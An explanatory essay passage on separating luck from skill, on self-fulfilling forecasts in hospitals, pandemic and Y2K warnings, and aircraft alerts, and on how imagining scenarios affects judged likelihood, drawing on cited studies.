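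In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) found this flaw in methods such as the Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns to predict which action someone took given the situation and the reward they eventually received. A user then asks for a high reward, and the network takes the action it predicts. In one test, a safe action always gave a reward of 1, while a gamble averaged −2.5 but sometimes also gave 1. A third of the cases that ended in 1 came from the gamble, so a system that imitated those cases would gamble a third of the time and average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17.

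Paster and colleagues' solution is to label each case with the average result of acting that way. In the first example, every gamble would be labelled 1 and every certain payment 5, so asking for 5 would lead to the certain payment. Real records aren't usually sorted by type of behaviour, so they trained a network to group them so that the groups reveal as little as possible about the luck involved. Their system scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling test.

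Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating success, if done exactly, cannot make the chosen kind of success less likely than it was under the behaviour in the records. This holds even for the system that always gambles, which receives 10 in 10% of cases, compared with about 5% for people in the records. But its average payoff falls from 3 to 1, because receiving 10 was not the real aim. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as choosing actions with a high upper tail instead of a high expectation.

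If the chosen measure of success matches what people want, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, the main weakness of imitating successes is that it may change behavior too little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If people had chosen them equally often, imitating the successes once would raise the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

Another way to separate luck from skill is to ask what a different action would have achieved under the same conditions. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by comparing the actual result with a model's estimate of the result of that other action. For the reservoir, this would mean replaying the same storm with a different gate setting. Most of the storms simulated earlier left the town dry whatever the operator did, so a dry town is usually poor evidence that she chose well.

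### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An action can also be associated with good results because the person who took it knew something. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns that whichever box is opened always contains the prize.

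Now suppose a system uses the model to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will calculate that the prize is certainly in box 1, when the real chance is one half. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that.

The system can fix this by treating its action as an *intervention*, something it sets itself and which is therefore not evidence about anything that came before. It keeps its original probabilities for where the prize is and averages the result of opening box 1 over both cases, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. It can still learn from what it finds in the box. If the system can see where the prize is before choosing, the two calculations agree.

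Conventional planners avoid this mistake because they treat an action as an input instead of predicting it. The mistake affects systems trained to predict actions and observations together, including language models that treat their own earlier statements as evidence.

The mistake can reverse a ranking. Suppose one storm in five is heavy, and the operator's predecessor always knew which ones would be. He opened the gates for heavy storms and left them shut for light ones, which never cause floods. Even with the gates open, one heavy storm in ten flooded the town. In his records, the flood rate is 10% with the gates open and zero with them shut. But for someone who doesn't know whether a storm will be heavy, opening the gates gives a flood risk of 1/5 × 1/10, or 2%. If a heavy storm always floods the town when the gates are shut, leaving them shut gives a risk of 20%.

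A planner would make the same mistake if it searched the records for the action that usually accompanies a dry town. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a system that treats its goal as an observation gains false information about its situation.

Treating actions as interventions also requires knowing what causes what. If someone always hid the prize in whichever box the system had already chosen, the system would be right to expect the prize.

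### Plans that nobody tries

The 20% figure rests on an untested belief, because the predecessor never left the gates shut in a heavy storm.

The economists Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, studied how false beliefs of this kind can last. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. They can still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes, because the players never see anything that contradicts them.

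A single planner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the operator thinks that leaving the gates shut gives a flood risk of 8%, when it is really 0.6%. She releases water before every storm and sees floods about 0.5% of the time, as her model projects for that policy, so she has no evidence that she is wasting water. If she had instead thought shut gates were safer than they are, she would have left them shut and eventually found out. Experience therefore tends to correct overrated plans, but it can leave underrated ones uncorrected indefinitely because the planner doesn't try them.

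In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) call such untested beliefs "superstitions". They argue that similar mistakes underlie the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern observed under one economic policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the change. A government may not discover such a mistake unless it switches policies.

This is the case for exploration, or sometimes trying a plan that doesn't look best in order to learn about it. Suppose the operator's usual plan is worth 5 per storm. She thinks a new plan has a 20% chance of being worth 8 and an 80% chance of being worth 3, so its expected value is 4. If she always picks the plan with the higher expected value, she will never try the new one. Trying it once would lower her result by 1 on average. But if that trial reveals the plan's true value, she has a 20% chance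 of gaining 3 on every later storm, an average gain of 0.6 per storm. The expected gain outweighs that loss if she expects at least two more storms after the trial.

If the trial also has a 1% chance of causing a flood that costs 1,000, its average cost rises from 1 to 11. She would then need at least 19 later storms to justify it, even if the plan were perfectly safe after the trial. The 1% is also hard to trust, since it comes from a model that has never been tested on this plan. And if a flood would end the operation, she might never get to use what she learned.

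*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* contrasts E³ and R-Max, which steer an automated planner towards poorly understood situations, with MOReL, which steers it away by treating them as dead ends. Seeking out uncertainty makes sense when mistakes do little harm and the planner can learn from them. The planner may then even benefit from the optimizer's curse, because trying an overrated plan shows that it was overrated. When mistakes do serious harm or there is no chance to collect more data, avoiding uncertainty is safer, but it leaves underrated plans untested.

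The operator can sometimes explore within a safety margin. In the earlier reachability example, she could safely wait two and a half hours before opening the gates, so she could spend two of those hours recording how quickly the water rises. She could use the measurements to improve her model of the inflow, but not to learn how much damage a flood would do.

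## How can a forecast be judged after people have acted on it?

The reservoir operator's predecessor opened the gates only before heavy storms, so open gates looked dangerous in his records. A forecast's record can mislead in a similar way. Once people act on a forecast, the outcome depends partly on what they did, so the forecast can look wrong even if it was good, or right even if it was harmful. Hospitals offer the clearest cases because many use prediction models to decide whom to treat and then count the results.

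### Two misleading records

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of death, which is correct if they go untreated. Their doctors see the forecast and give a treatment that halves the risk, so 20 patients die instead of 40. Compared with the number of deaths, the forecast will look twice as high as it should have been, even though it helped save 20 lives.

A second model gives another 100 patients a 60% risk. With treatment, 45 of them would die. The doctors take 60% to mean that treatment is futile and withhold it, and 60 patients die. The model now looks perfectly accurate, although 15 more patients died than if the doctors had treated them.

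As with the newspaper and the bank, the second case has two fixed points. A forecast of 45% would also have been correct, because doctors who saw it would have treated the patients.

The 60 deaths also aren't evidence of whether the treatment works, because 60 patients die without it whether it is effective or useless. Lowe reports Kopec's general point that publishing a prediction can change what we can infer if it comes true.

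*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in the care of coma patients. If doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support, the patient dies whether or not the prediction was right. Some of these patients would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, and "transformative" if it changes the outcome itself. Doctors can't tell from the death alone which kind of prophecy they made, so they learn little even from a correct prognosis.

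### Accurate models that do harm

Researchers usually check a medical prediction model for calibration and discrimination. The model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that 40% of the patients with a predicted risk of 40% later have the event. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

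A model can discriminate well between outcomes and still cause harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a clinic gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it builds a model to predict six-month survival and starts treating only those with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. This denies radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

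Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive. Under the new policy, 60 still survive in the slow-growing group, but only 20 survive in the fast-growing group. Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups.

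The formal result covers a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one and now uses a model to choose which of two groups to treat. It assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital gives it to the one with the better outlook, the AUC cannot fall. The new policy takes a helpful treatment away from the other group if the hospital used to treat everyone, but gives one to the group with the better outlook if it used to treat no one.

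A helpful model can also lose discrimination. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a 40% risk of death and 100 with a 10% risk if untreated. It starts treating the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 20%. This saves 20 lives, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged policies only by AUC would keep the radiotherapy policy and withdraw this one.

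In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient records, so they don't show how common such policies are. The proof also doesn't cover the usual case, in which a hospital has treated some patients of each kind.

A second theorem shows that, under similar conditions, a model that is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after doctors start using it has changed nobody's risk. For each group of patients, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. The 60% model does not contradict this. If the hospital had previously treated such patients, 45% of them died, so the model was wrong about the old records and became right only when doctors followed it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model that stays calibrated useless for treatment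 decisions, though it might still help a family prepare.

### Retraining on the results

In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) point out that the better a model and its treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting it to new data may not be the best response. If the hospital in the first case retrains its model on the treated patients, it will predict a risk of 20%. Doctors who treat only patients with a risk above 30% will then stop treating such patients, and 40% of them will die. Retraining again will return the forecast to 40%, so the hospital will alternate between two wrong forecasts, like the dam operator with her single flood figure.

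Retraining can also entrench a harmful forecast. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital therefore excludes such patients, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital won't find out because it no longer offers them the treatment.

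I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation based on intensive-care data in which models that predicted kidney injury and death could impair each other's performance as well as their own. The University of Michigan's account of the study, *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, stresses the need to track which patients the predictions affected.

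With such a log, a hospital could give those patients less weight when it retrains the model. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes this, along with learning from patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor one. But doctors who persist against a bad prognosis have often noticed something hopeful about the patient, so these patients' results may make treatment look better than it would be for everyone else.

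### Warnings that people heeded

Public warnings raise the same problem on a larger scale, usually with only one outcome to examine. In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything to slow the spread. A national lockdown began a week later, and by the end of the year fewer than 100,000 people had died. The projection assumed no response, and the same team had projected far fewer deaths under strict restrictions. The lower toll therefore doesn't prove that the model failed, although some critics said it did.

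Crediting the lockdown with saving 400,000 lives would also be wrong, because many people were already staying at home before it began and more would surely have done so as deaths rose. The Imperial team themselves called a complete lack of reaction unlikely. Some of the gap could also come from errors in the model, and the death count alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these faults. Very little went wrong on 1 January, either because the repairs had worked or because the danger had been small.

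Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. This is the best evidence that some of the money was wasted, but it is not decisive, because those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already corrected. Some of the remaining faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and about 150 of them were wrongly told that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

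A successful precaution therefore tends to look wasteful, which is often called the *preparedness paradox*. Whenever the reservoir operator releases water early, the townspeople see the lost water but not any flood that the release prevented. A mayor who wants to be re-elected may decide that releases aren't worth the complaints. But a flood that she did nothing to prevent could end her career, and she can claim credit for every year without one. So it isn't obvious whether politicians will take too few precautions or too many.

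The paradox also gives bad forecasters an excuse. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. Anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can tell a similar story. But the claim that people averted a disaster by heeding a warning needs evidence that the disaster would otherwise have happened, that people changed what they did, and that the change was early and large enough to prevent it.

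### Stating the condition in advance

The simplest safeguard is to state the assumptions behind each number before anyone acts on it. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) recommends that models meant to guide treatment give the patient's risk under each option. In the first case, the risks would be 40% without treatment and 20% with it. When the doctors treat everyone and 20 patients die, the deaths match the forecast for treated patients.

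Many existing models instead give the risk under whatever care patients used to receive. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a model meant to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had been treating them intensively. Sending them home because of that prediction would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

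Adding treatment as an input doesn't necessarily solve this. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the New Zealand model PREDICT estimates a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the input to "no medication" lowers the estimate to 11%. The likely reason is that people on medication tend to have other health problems that the model leaves out, so the difference doesn't mean she should stop taking it. To estimate her risk with and without medication properly, researchers need data from randomized trials, or records that include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

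For a public warning, the forecaster should also specify what would count as heeding it and what would happen then. If the warning is only that "thousands of systems will fail unless companies repair them," the forecaster can credit repairs for a low number of failures, however few repairs were made. The forecast could be proved wrong if it said, "If companies repair 90% of their critical systems by December, fewer than 100 will fail." Even then, as at the reservoir, the outcome tests only the projection whose condition came true.

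### Withholding the forecast at random

A hospital can learn what would have happened without a forecast by hiding it for a randomly chosen half of its patients. In the first case, suppose doctors who don't see the forecast leave the patients untreated. About 40 in every 100 will die when the forecast is hidden and 20 when it is shown, so the model was right and showing its forecast saved lives. In the second case, suppose doctors who don't see the forecast treat the patients as usual. About 45 in every 100 will die when it is hidden and 60 when it is shown, so showing it did harm.

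A gap of 20 percentage points would probably be visible with 100 patients in each group. The hospital would need about 1,500 in each to reliably detect a fall from 40% to 35%. Doctors who see forecasts for some patients may also start to treat similar patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour *cluster-randomized trials*, which give the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

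These trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues note that the model may be out of date by the time they finish. Applying the result to a newer version requires assumptions. *Just Trial Once* (2025), for example, assumes that a better-performing model does not make patients worse off as long as their treatment stays the same. But a new model usually changes who gets treated, and the old trial may have no data on how an alert affects those patients.

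Some hospitals routinely give a preventive treatment and want to know how well a model predicts what would happen without it. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that ordinary records are a poor guide because the treatment may have changed treated patients' outcomes, and untreated patients are usually a selected group, such as those below a risk threshold. The hospital could pause the treatment, but the staff who provide it would need other work. Assigning the treatment at random lets them continue their work and lets the hospital score the model fairly on the untreated group.

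Judging a model only on untreated patients leaves half the data unused. But adding the treated patients without reweighting them can favour the wrong model, because a model that gives high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most will look worse once treatment has helped them. Chen and colleagues reweight the treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the event without treatment. In their tests, this picked the better model more often than using the untreated group alone, but it depends on good estimates of each patient's risk without treatment and of the treatment's effect.

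A hospital that cannot randomize may be able to estimate the effect of acting on its predictions by comparing patients just above and just below its threshold for extra care. If patients with a predicted risk above 30% get extra care, those at 31% should be much like those at 29%, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 30% is probably due to the policy. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change over time, where one patient's outcome can affect how doctors treat the next. The method measures the effect of assigning patients to extra care, whether or not they receive it, and shows little about patients whose risk is far from 30%.

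An easier option is to hide every forecast for a while. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes this as a *silent trial*, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its predictions. If the hospital in the second case had been treating its patients as usual, a silent trial would have shown a death rate of 45% instead of 60% before anyone lost treatment. But it would not have revealed the asthma problem, because those patients would have continued to receive intensive care and do well, and the model would have passed.

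None of this works well for a national warning. A government can hardly hide a pandemic forecast from half the population, and infections spread between the people who saw it and those who didn't. Comparing countries is easier, but countries differ in many other ways, and their governments read each other's forecasts.

### Checking the steps in between

A forecast can change an outcome only through a chain of events, and investigators can often observe part of it. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often hospital clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them, a model that seems to overstate risk may be helping to prevent the outcomes it predicts.

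Checking whether doctors acted on a forecast is better at refuting the claim that they prevented the predicted deaths than at confirming it. If a model predicts 40 deaths, 20 patients die and nobody changed their treatment, the developers can't claim that doctors heeded the warning. But if doctors did treat everyone, the treatment may have prevented 20 deaths, or it may have done nothing and the model overestimated the risk. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about how well the treatment works, preferably from a randomized trial.

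For the pandemic, phone records and surveys showed that people did change their behaviour, with far fewer contacts in the spring of 2020. Researchers could also test some of the model's assumptions. The Imperial team had assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die. Antibody tests that summer suggested that roughly 6% of adults in England had been infected, and comparing this with the number of deaths gave a similar fatality rate. This supports one part of the 510,000 figure, but it doesn't show how many people would have caught the virus if nobody had reacted.

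Engineers checking for the year 2000 problem set test systems' clocks forward and found faults, which shows that some programs would have failed if left unrepaired. To judge whether repairing them in advance was worth the money, we would also need to know how much damage the failures would have done and how quickly staff could have fixed them afterwards.

### Replaying encounters without the alert

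Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft, projects their paths a short time ahead and, if one is likely to come too close, issues an alert to climb or descend. Almost every alert ends without a collision, but this is weak evidence of how well the system works, because pilots usually follow the alerts and most of the encounters would have ended safely anyway.

Engineers therefore simulate each encounter twice, once with the alerts and once without. They take the encounters from radar recordings or generate them from statistical models of those recordings, and count how often the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If this happens in 200 of 10,000 encounters without alerts and in 20 with them, the system removed 90% of the risk. The paired runs also show how many of those 20 encounters would have been safe without an alert. If five would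 have been, the system prevented 185 near-collisions and caused five.

This works because an aircraft's motion over half a minute is fairly easy to predict. A hospital could rerun its patients' records through a model in the same way, but it could not simulate as reliably how each patient would have fared under different treatment. Even for aircraft, if the pilots in a recording were already responding to an alert, engineers have to estimate where they would have flown without it.

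The simulation must also assume how pilots respond, commonly that they start to manoeuvre in the indicated direction within five seconds of the first alert. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew received an alert to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. In a replay where every pilot obeyed the alerts, that encounter would have counted as safe.

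## Does imagining a scenario make it seem more likely, or make it happen?

Engineers who replay an aircraft encounter count how many runs end badly, but people who imagine the future seldom count outcomes. They imagine one or two courses of events and judge how likely each is by how easily it comes to mind. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this rule of thumb the *simulation heuristic* in 1982. Imagining an event can therefore make it seem more likely without changing its actual likelihood. If the event depends on what the person does, imagining it can also change its actual likelihood, though not always in the direction the person hopes.

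### Ease as a stand-in for probability

The simulation heuristic grew out of earlier work by the same psychologists. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, ran experiments with 877 people and found that they judged how common things were by how easily examples came to mind. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall. When there are no past examples, people have to construct one. It is easier to imagine missing a flight because of a traffic jam than because of a meteorite, and traffic jams are the more likely cause. But ease also depends on what someone has read lately and whether they have imagined the event before, neither of which affects the chance of missing the flight.

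Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. Both groups were predicting the same election, so their average judgements couldn't both be right. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined the previous year's college football champions having a good or a bad season. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major post-season match, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

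Earlier researchers had thought such effects came from explaining an event, which supplies reasons for expecting it. Carroll asked some of the students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it, and adding the explanation made no difference.

If events seem likelier when they are easy to imagine, then struggling to imagine something should make it seem *less* likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985). Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students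 who only read about them. Those who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A planner who can't picture a failure may therefore wrongly take that as a sign of safety.

Ease of imagining can also affect how people weigh a probability that someone else gives them. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to a defendant's claim that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match. "0.1%" and "one person in 1,000" are equal, but only the second, applied to a city of a million, brings to mind a thousand such people.

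### Imagining the same thing again

Running a simulation four times with the same random numbers gives the same result each time, so the repeats provide no information about how probable that result is. When people imagine the same scenario repeatedly, they don't seem to treat the repeats as uninformative.

For *Get Real* (2013), Szpunar and Schacter asked 30 students to list people, places and objects they knew, then combined the items at random. A student might get a cousin, a football ground and a mobile phone, and have 12.5 seconds to imagine a positive, negative or neutral encounter involving all three within the next five years. Each student imagined 90 encounters. The next day they imagined half of them three more times, took a ten-minute break, then imagined all 90 again and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

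Positive events averaged 2.81 if the student had imagined them four times that day and 2.47 if only once. For negative events, the averages were 2.77 and 2.27. For neutral events, they were 2.79 and 2.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

All three kinds of event therefore ended up at about 2.8. The students had at first found the emotional events less plausible than the neutral ones, which seems reasonable, since much of life is uneventful. Repetition removed that difference, perhaps partly by adding detail. Although Szpunar and Schacter had told the students not to embellish, the students rated the repeated events as more detailed. Those whose ratings of ease, detail and emotional arousal rose most also tended to raise their plausibility ratings most, but a correlation among 30 people can't show which of these was the cause.

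Plausibility is also looser than probability. Someone can find it quite plausible that they will argue with a cousin at a football ground and still put the chance at one in 10,000. Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility because people might have rated the likelihood of all such specific events at the bottom of the scale.

### Vivid futures that seem no likelier

The effect is much less dependable in more recent experiments, which have looked at events that people care about and can partly control. Hallford, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Selective effects of focusing on spatial details in episodic future thinking*, asked 54 adults for five pleasant things they might do but hadn't yet planned. On two later occasions an interviewer questioned them about each event for two minutes, once about what would happen and once about the layout of the place. On a nine-point scale, vividness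 rose from 6.4 to 7.0 after the interview about what would happen and to 7.3 after the one about layout. The participants also felt more in control of whether the events took place. But their rating of how likely they were to do these things stayed at about 7.1, which suggests that judged likelihood doesn't simply follow vividness.

A study of personal goals found a similar result. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students rate how likely they were to achieve their nine most important goals, from 0 to 6. One group then imagined achieving each goal three times, for 15 seconds each time. The others imagined unrelated pleasant events, pictured neutral scenes or searched for rotated letters on a screen. Immediately afterwards, the analysis found no difference between the groups' ratings.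 Ten minutes later, it found that students who had imagined their goals rated them 0.31 points less likely than those who had searched for letters.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that imagining success may substitute for achieving it and so reduce motivation, but the students who imagined their goals probably ended up about as confident as the others. The estimated difference of 0.31 compares students who found their tasks equally emotional, whereas imagining one's goals was far more emotional than looking for letters (4.4 against 0.9 on a seven-point scale). In the same analysis, each extra point of emotion went with a rise of 0.08 in judged likelihood, so the 3.5-point gap in emotion adds 0.28 and cancels nearly all of the difference. The students who imagined their goals had also started out confident, with averages of around 4.7 out of 6, and had presumably pictured these goals many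 times before.

Participants in all such studies may guess what the researcher hopes to find. To get around this, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2024), in *The implicit power of positive thinking*, measured reaction times. The screen showed "I expect" or "I don't expect" with a word such as "happiness" or "failure", and 73 students pressed a key for true or false. They answered as an optimist would in some rounds and as a pessimist would in others. Students who were faster as optimists than as pessimists got higher scores, on a scale from −2 to 2.

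Compared with picturing neutral scenes, imagining pleasant events raised scores for only one of the four kinds of statement, "I don't expect" followed by something bad. The difference was gone ten minutes later. Scores rose from 0.05 to 0.26 in the group that imagined pleasant events and fell from 0.27 to 0.12 in the neutral group. Because the groups started apart, some of that change may just be a chance initial difference disappearing.

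Imagining an event therefore seems to make people judge it more likely when they have little other information or no settled opinion about it, as with elections, invented diseases and random encounters. The effect is weak or absent for their own plans.

### Why a longer story can sound more probable

Detail helps people to imagine a scenario, but it also makes the scenario less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. For any two events A and B,

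P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

In the earlier model of the drive to the airport, the family had a 13.3% chance of missing their flight. The chance that they meet an accident, then queue for more than half an hour and miss the flight is 1/5 × 1/3, or 6.7%. The longer description can't be more probable than the shorter one, because every morning that fits the longer one also fits the shorter one. Someone who judges the longer one more probable commits the *conjunction fallacy*.

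Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated this in the early 1980s. They asked some students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year, and asked others for the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answers were about 2% for any such flood and 3% for one caused by an earthquake.

The longer story is persuasive because it contains a cause. If there is an accident, the family has a 67% chance of missing the flight, so the ending seems to follow. A listener who judges the story by how well the ending follows is in effect estimating the chance of missing the flight given an accident, and leaves out the four mornings in five when there is no accident.

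Some psychologists think that experiments of this kind exaggerate the problem. In the best-known one, people decide whether a woman called Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Some may choose the second because they take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. Far fewer people make the error when asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. This objection applies less to the flood question, because each student saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with.

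Lists have a related effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* in 1994 to explain it. In their account, people judge a description by how much support they can find for it, and the judged probability of A as against B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the strength of that support. Listing the ways in which A could happen tends to increase s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes each one more prominent.

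Suppose the reservoir operator wonders whether the gates will fail to open in the next storm. She finds support of 1 for failure and 9 for success, so she judges the risk to be 10%. A colleague then asks separately about debris jamming the gates, a power cut, and any other fault. Her support for these is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which adds up to 1.8. Her judged risk rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17%, even though nothing has happened to the gates.

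The higher figure can be the more accurate one. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The true share was above 90%, so listing causes made the estimate more accurate. An operator whose model left out jammed gates would benefit from a list too, but she should use it to find missing scenarios and get their probabilities from maintenance records.

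### From imagining to doing

Thinking about an event can affect whether it happens if it is something the person will choose to do, unlike the election in Carroll's experiment.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published an experiment with homeowners in Arizona who were about to be offered cable television. Some only heard about its benefits, while others also imagined enjoying them at home. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Gaesser (2013), in *Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy*, points out that people's stated willingness to subscribe just after imagining it predicted who had done so two or three months later. In other experiments in the series, people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think it more likely to happen to them, but there is no reason to think that imagining an arrest made one more likely.

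Gaesser also describes an experiment in which students imagined voting in a presidential election the next day. Some pictured it through their own eyes, and others pictured themselves from outside, as an observer would. About 90% of those who had taken the observer's view later reported voting, compared with 72% of the rest. Lisa Libby and her colleagues, who ran the experiment, thought that watching themselves vote encourages people to believe they are the kind of person who votes.

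Predicting one's own conduct can also change it. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% predicted that they would. When someone later made the request, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not. The 49% forecast was 45 percentage points above what people did without predicting, but only 18 points above what they did after predicting. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". Someone who compared only the forecast with the later result would think the volunteers were mildly overoptimistic, and would miss that most of those who agreed did so because of the prediction.

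Researchers now call this the *question-behaviour effect*, and on average it is much smaller than Sherman found. Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests in 2016 and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of that size raises the share to about 60%. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues pooled randomized trials on health behaviour, such as exercise and screening, and found an effect of only 0.09, which would raise 50% to about 54%.

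Even these averages may be too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so small studies that happened to find a large effect are over-represented. Rodrigues and colleagues found signs of this in the trials they examined, many of which also had design weaknesses. For example, in a small 1987 voting experiment, turnout was 87% among students who had predicted whether they would vote and 62% among those who had not. A much larger 2003 replication found no reliable effect.

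Imagining a wished-for event can also make it less likely. Some experiments have found that people who fantasise about success afterwards have less energy to pursue it. The effect seems to depend on what they picture. Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor reported in 1999 that students who spent a few minutes a day imagining themselves studying for an exam studied more and scored higher than students who imagined getting a good mark. Picturing the work gave them steps to take towards the mark that both groups wanted. A teacher's or employer's expectations affect people through how they are treated, but a person's own imagined future has to work through their own effort.

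### Imagining the other outcome

Since picturing one outcome makes it seem more likely, an obvious remedy is to picture another. The best-known evidence comes from a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. Students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. They tended to find fault with the study they disagreed with and came away more convinced than before. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help. But the bias largely disappeared when the researchers told students to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite.

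That experiment was about weighing evidence. In a 1995 study closer to the present question, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that explaining a second outcome could undo the effect of having explained a first, as long as the second was plausible. The need for plausibility fits the result for the inflamed liver. If an alternative is hard to imagine, trying to imagine it may make the original outcome seem more inevitable. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker showed this in 2002 by asking people how a historical conflict might have turned out differently. Those who had to think of ten ways found it difficult, and judged the actual outcome more inevitable than those who had to think of two.

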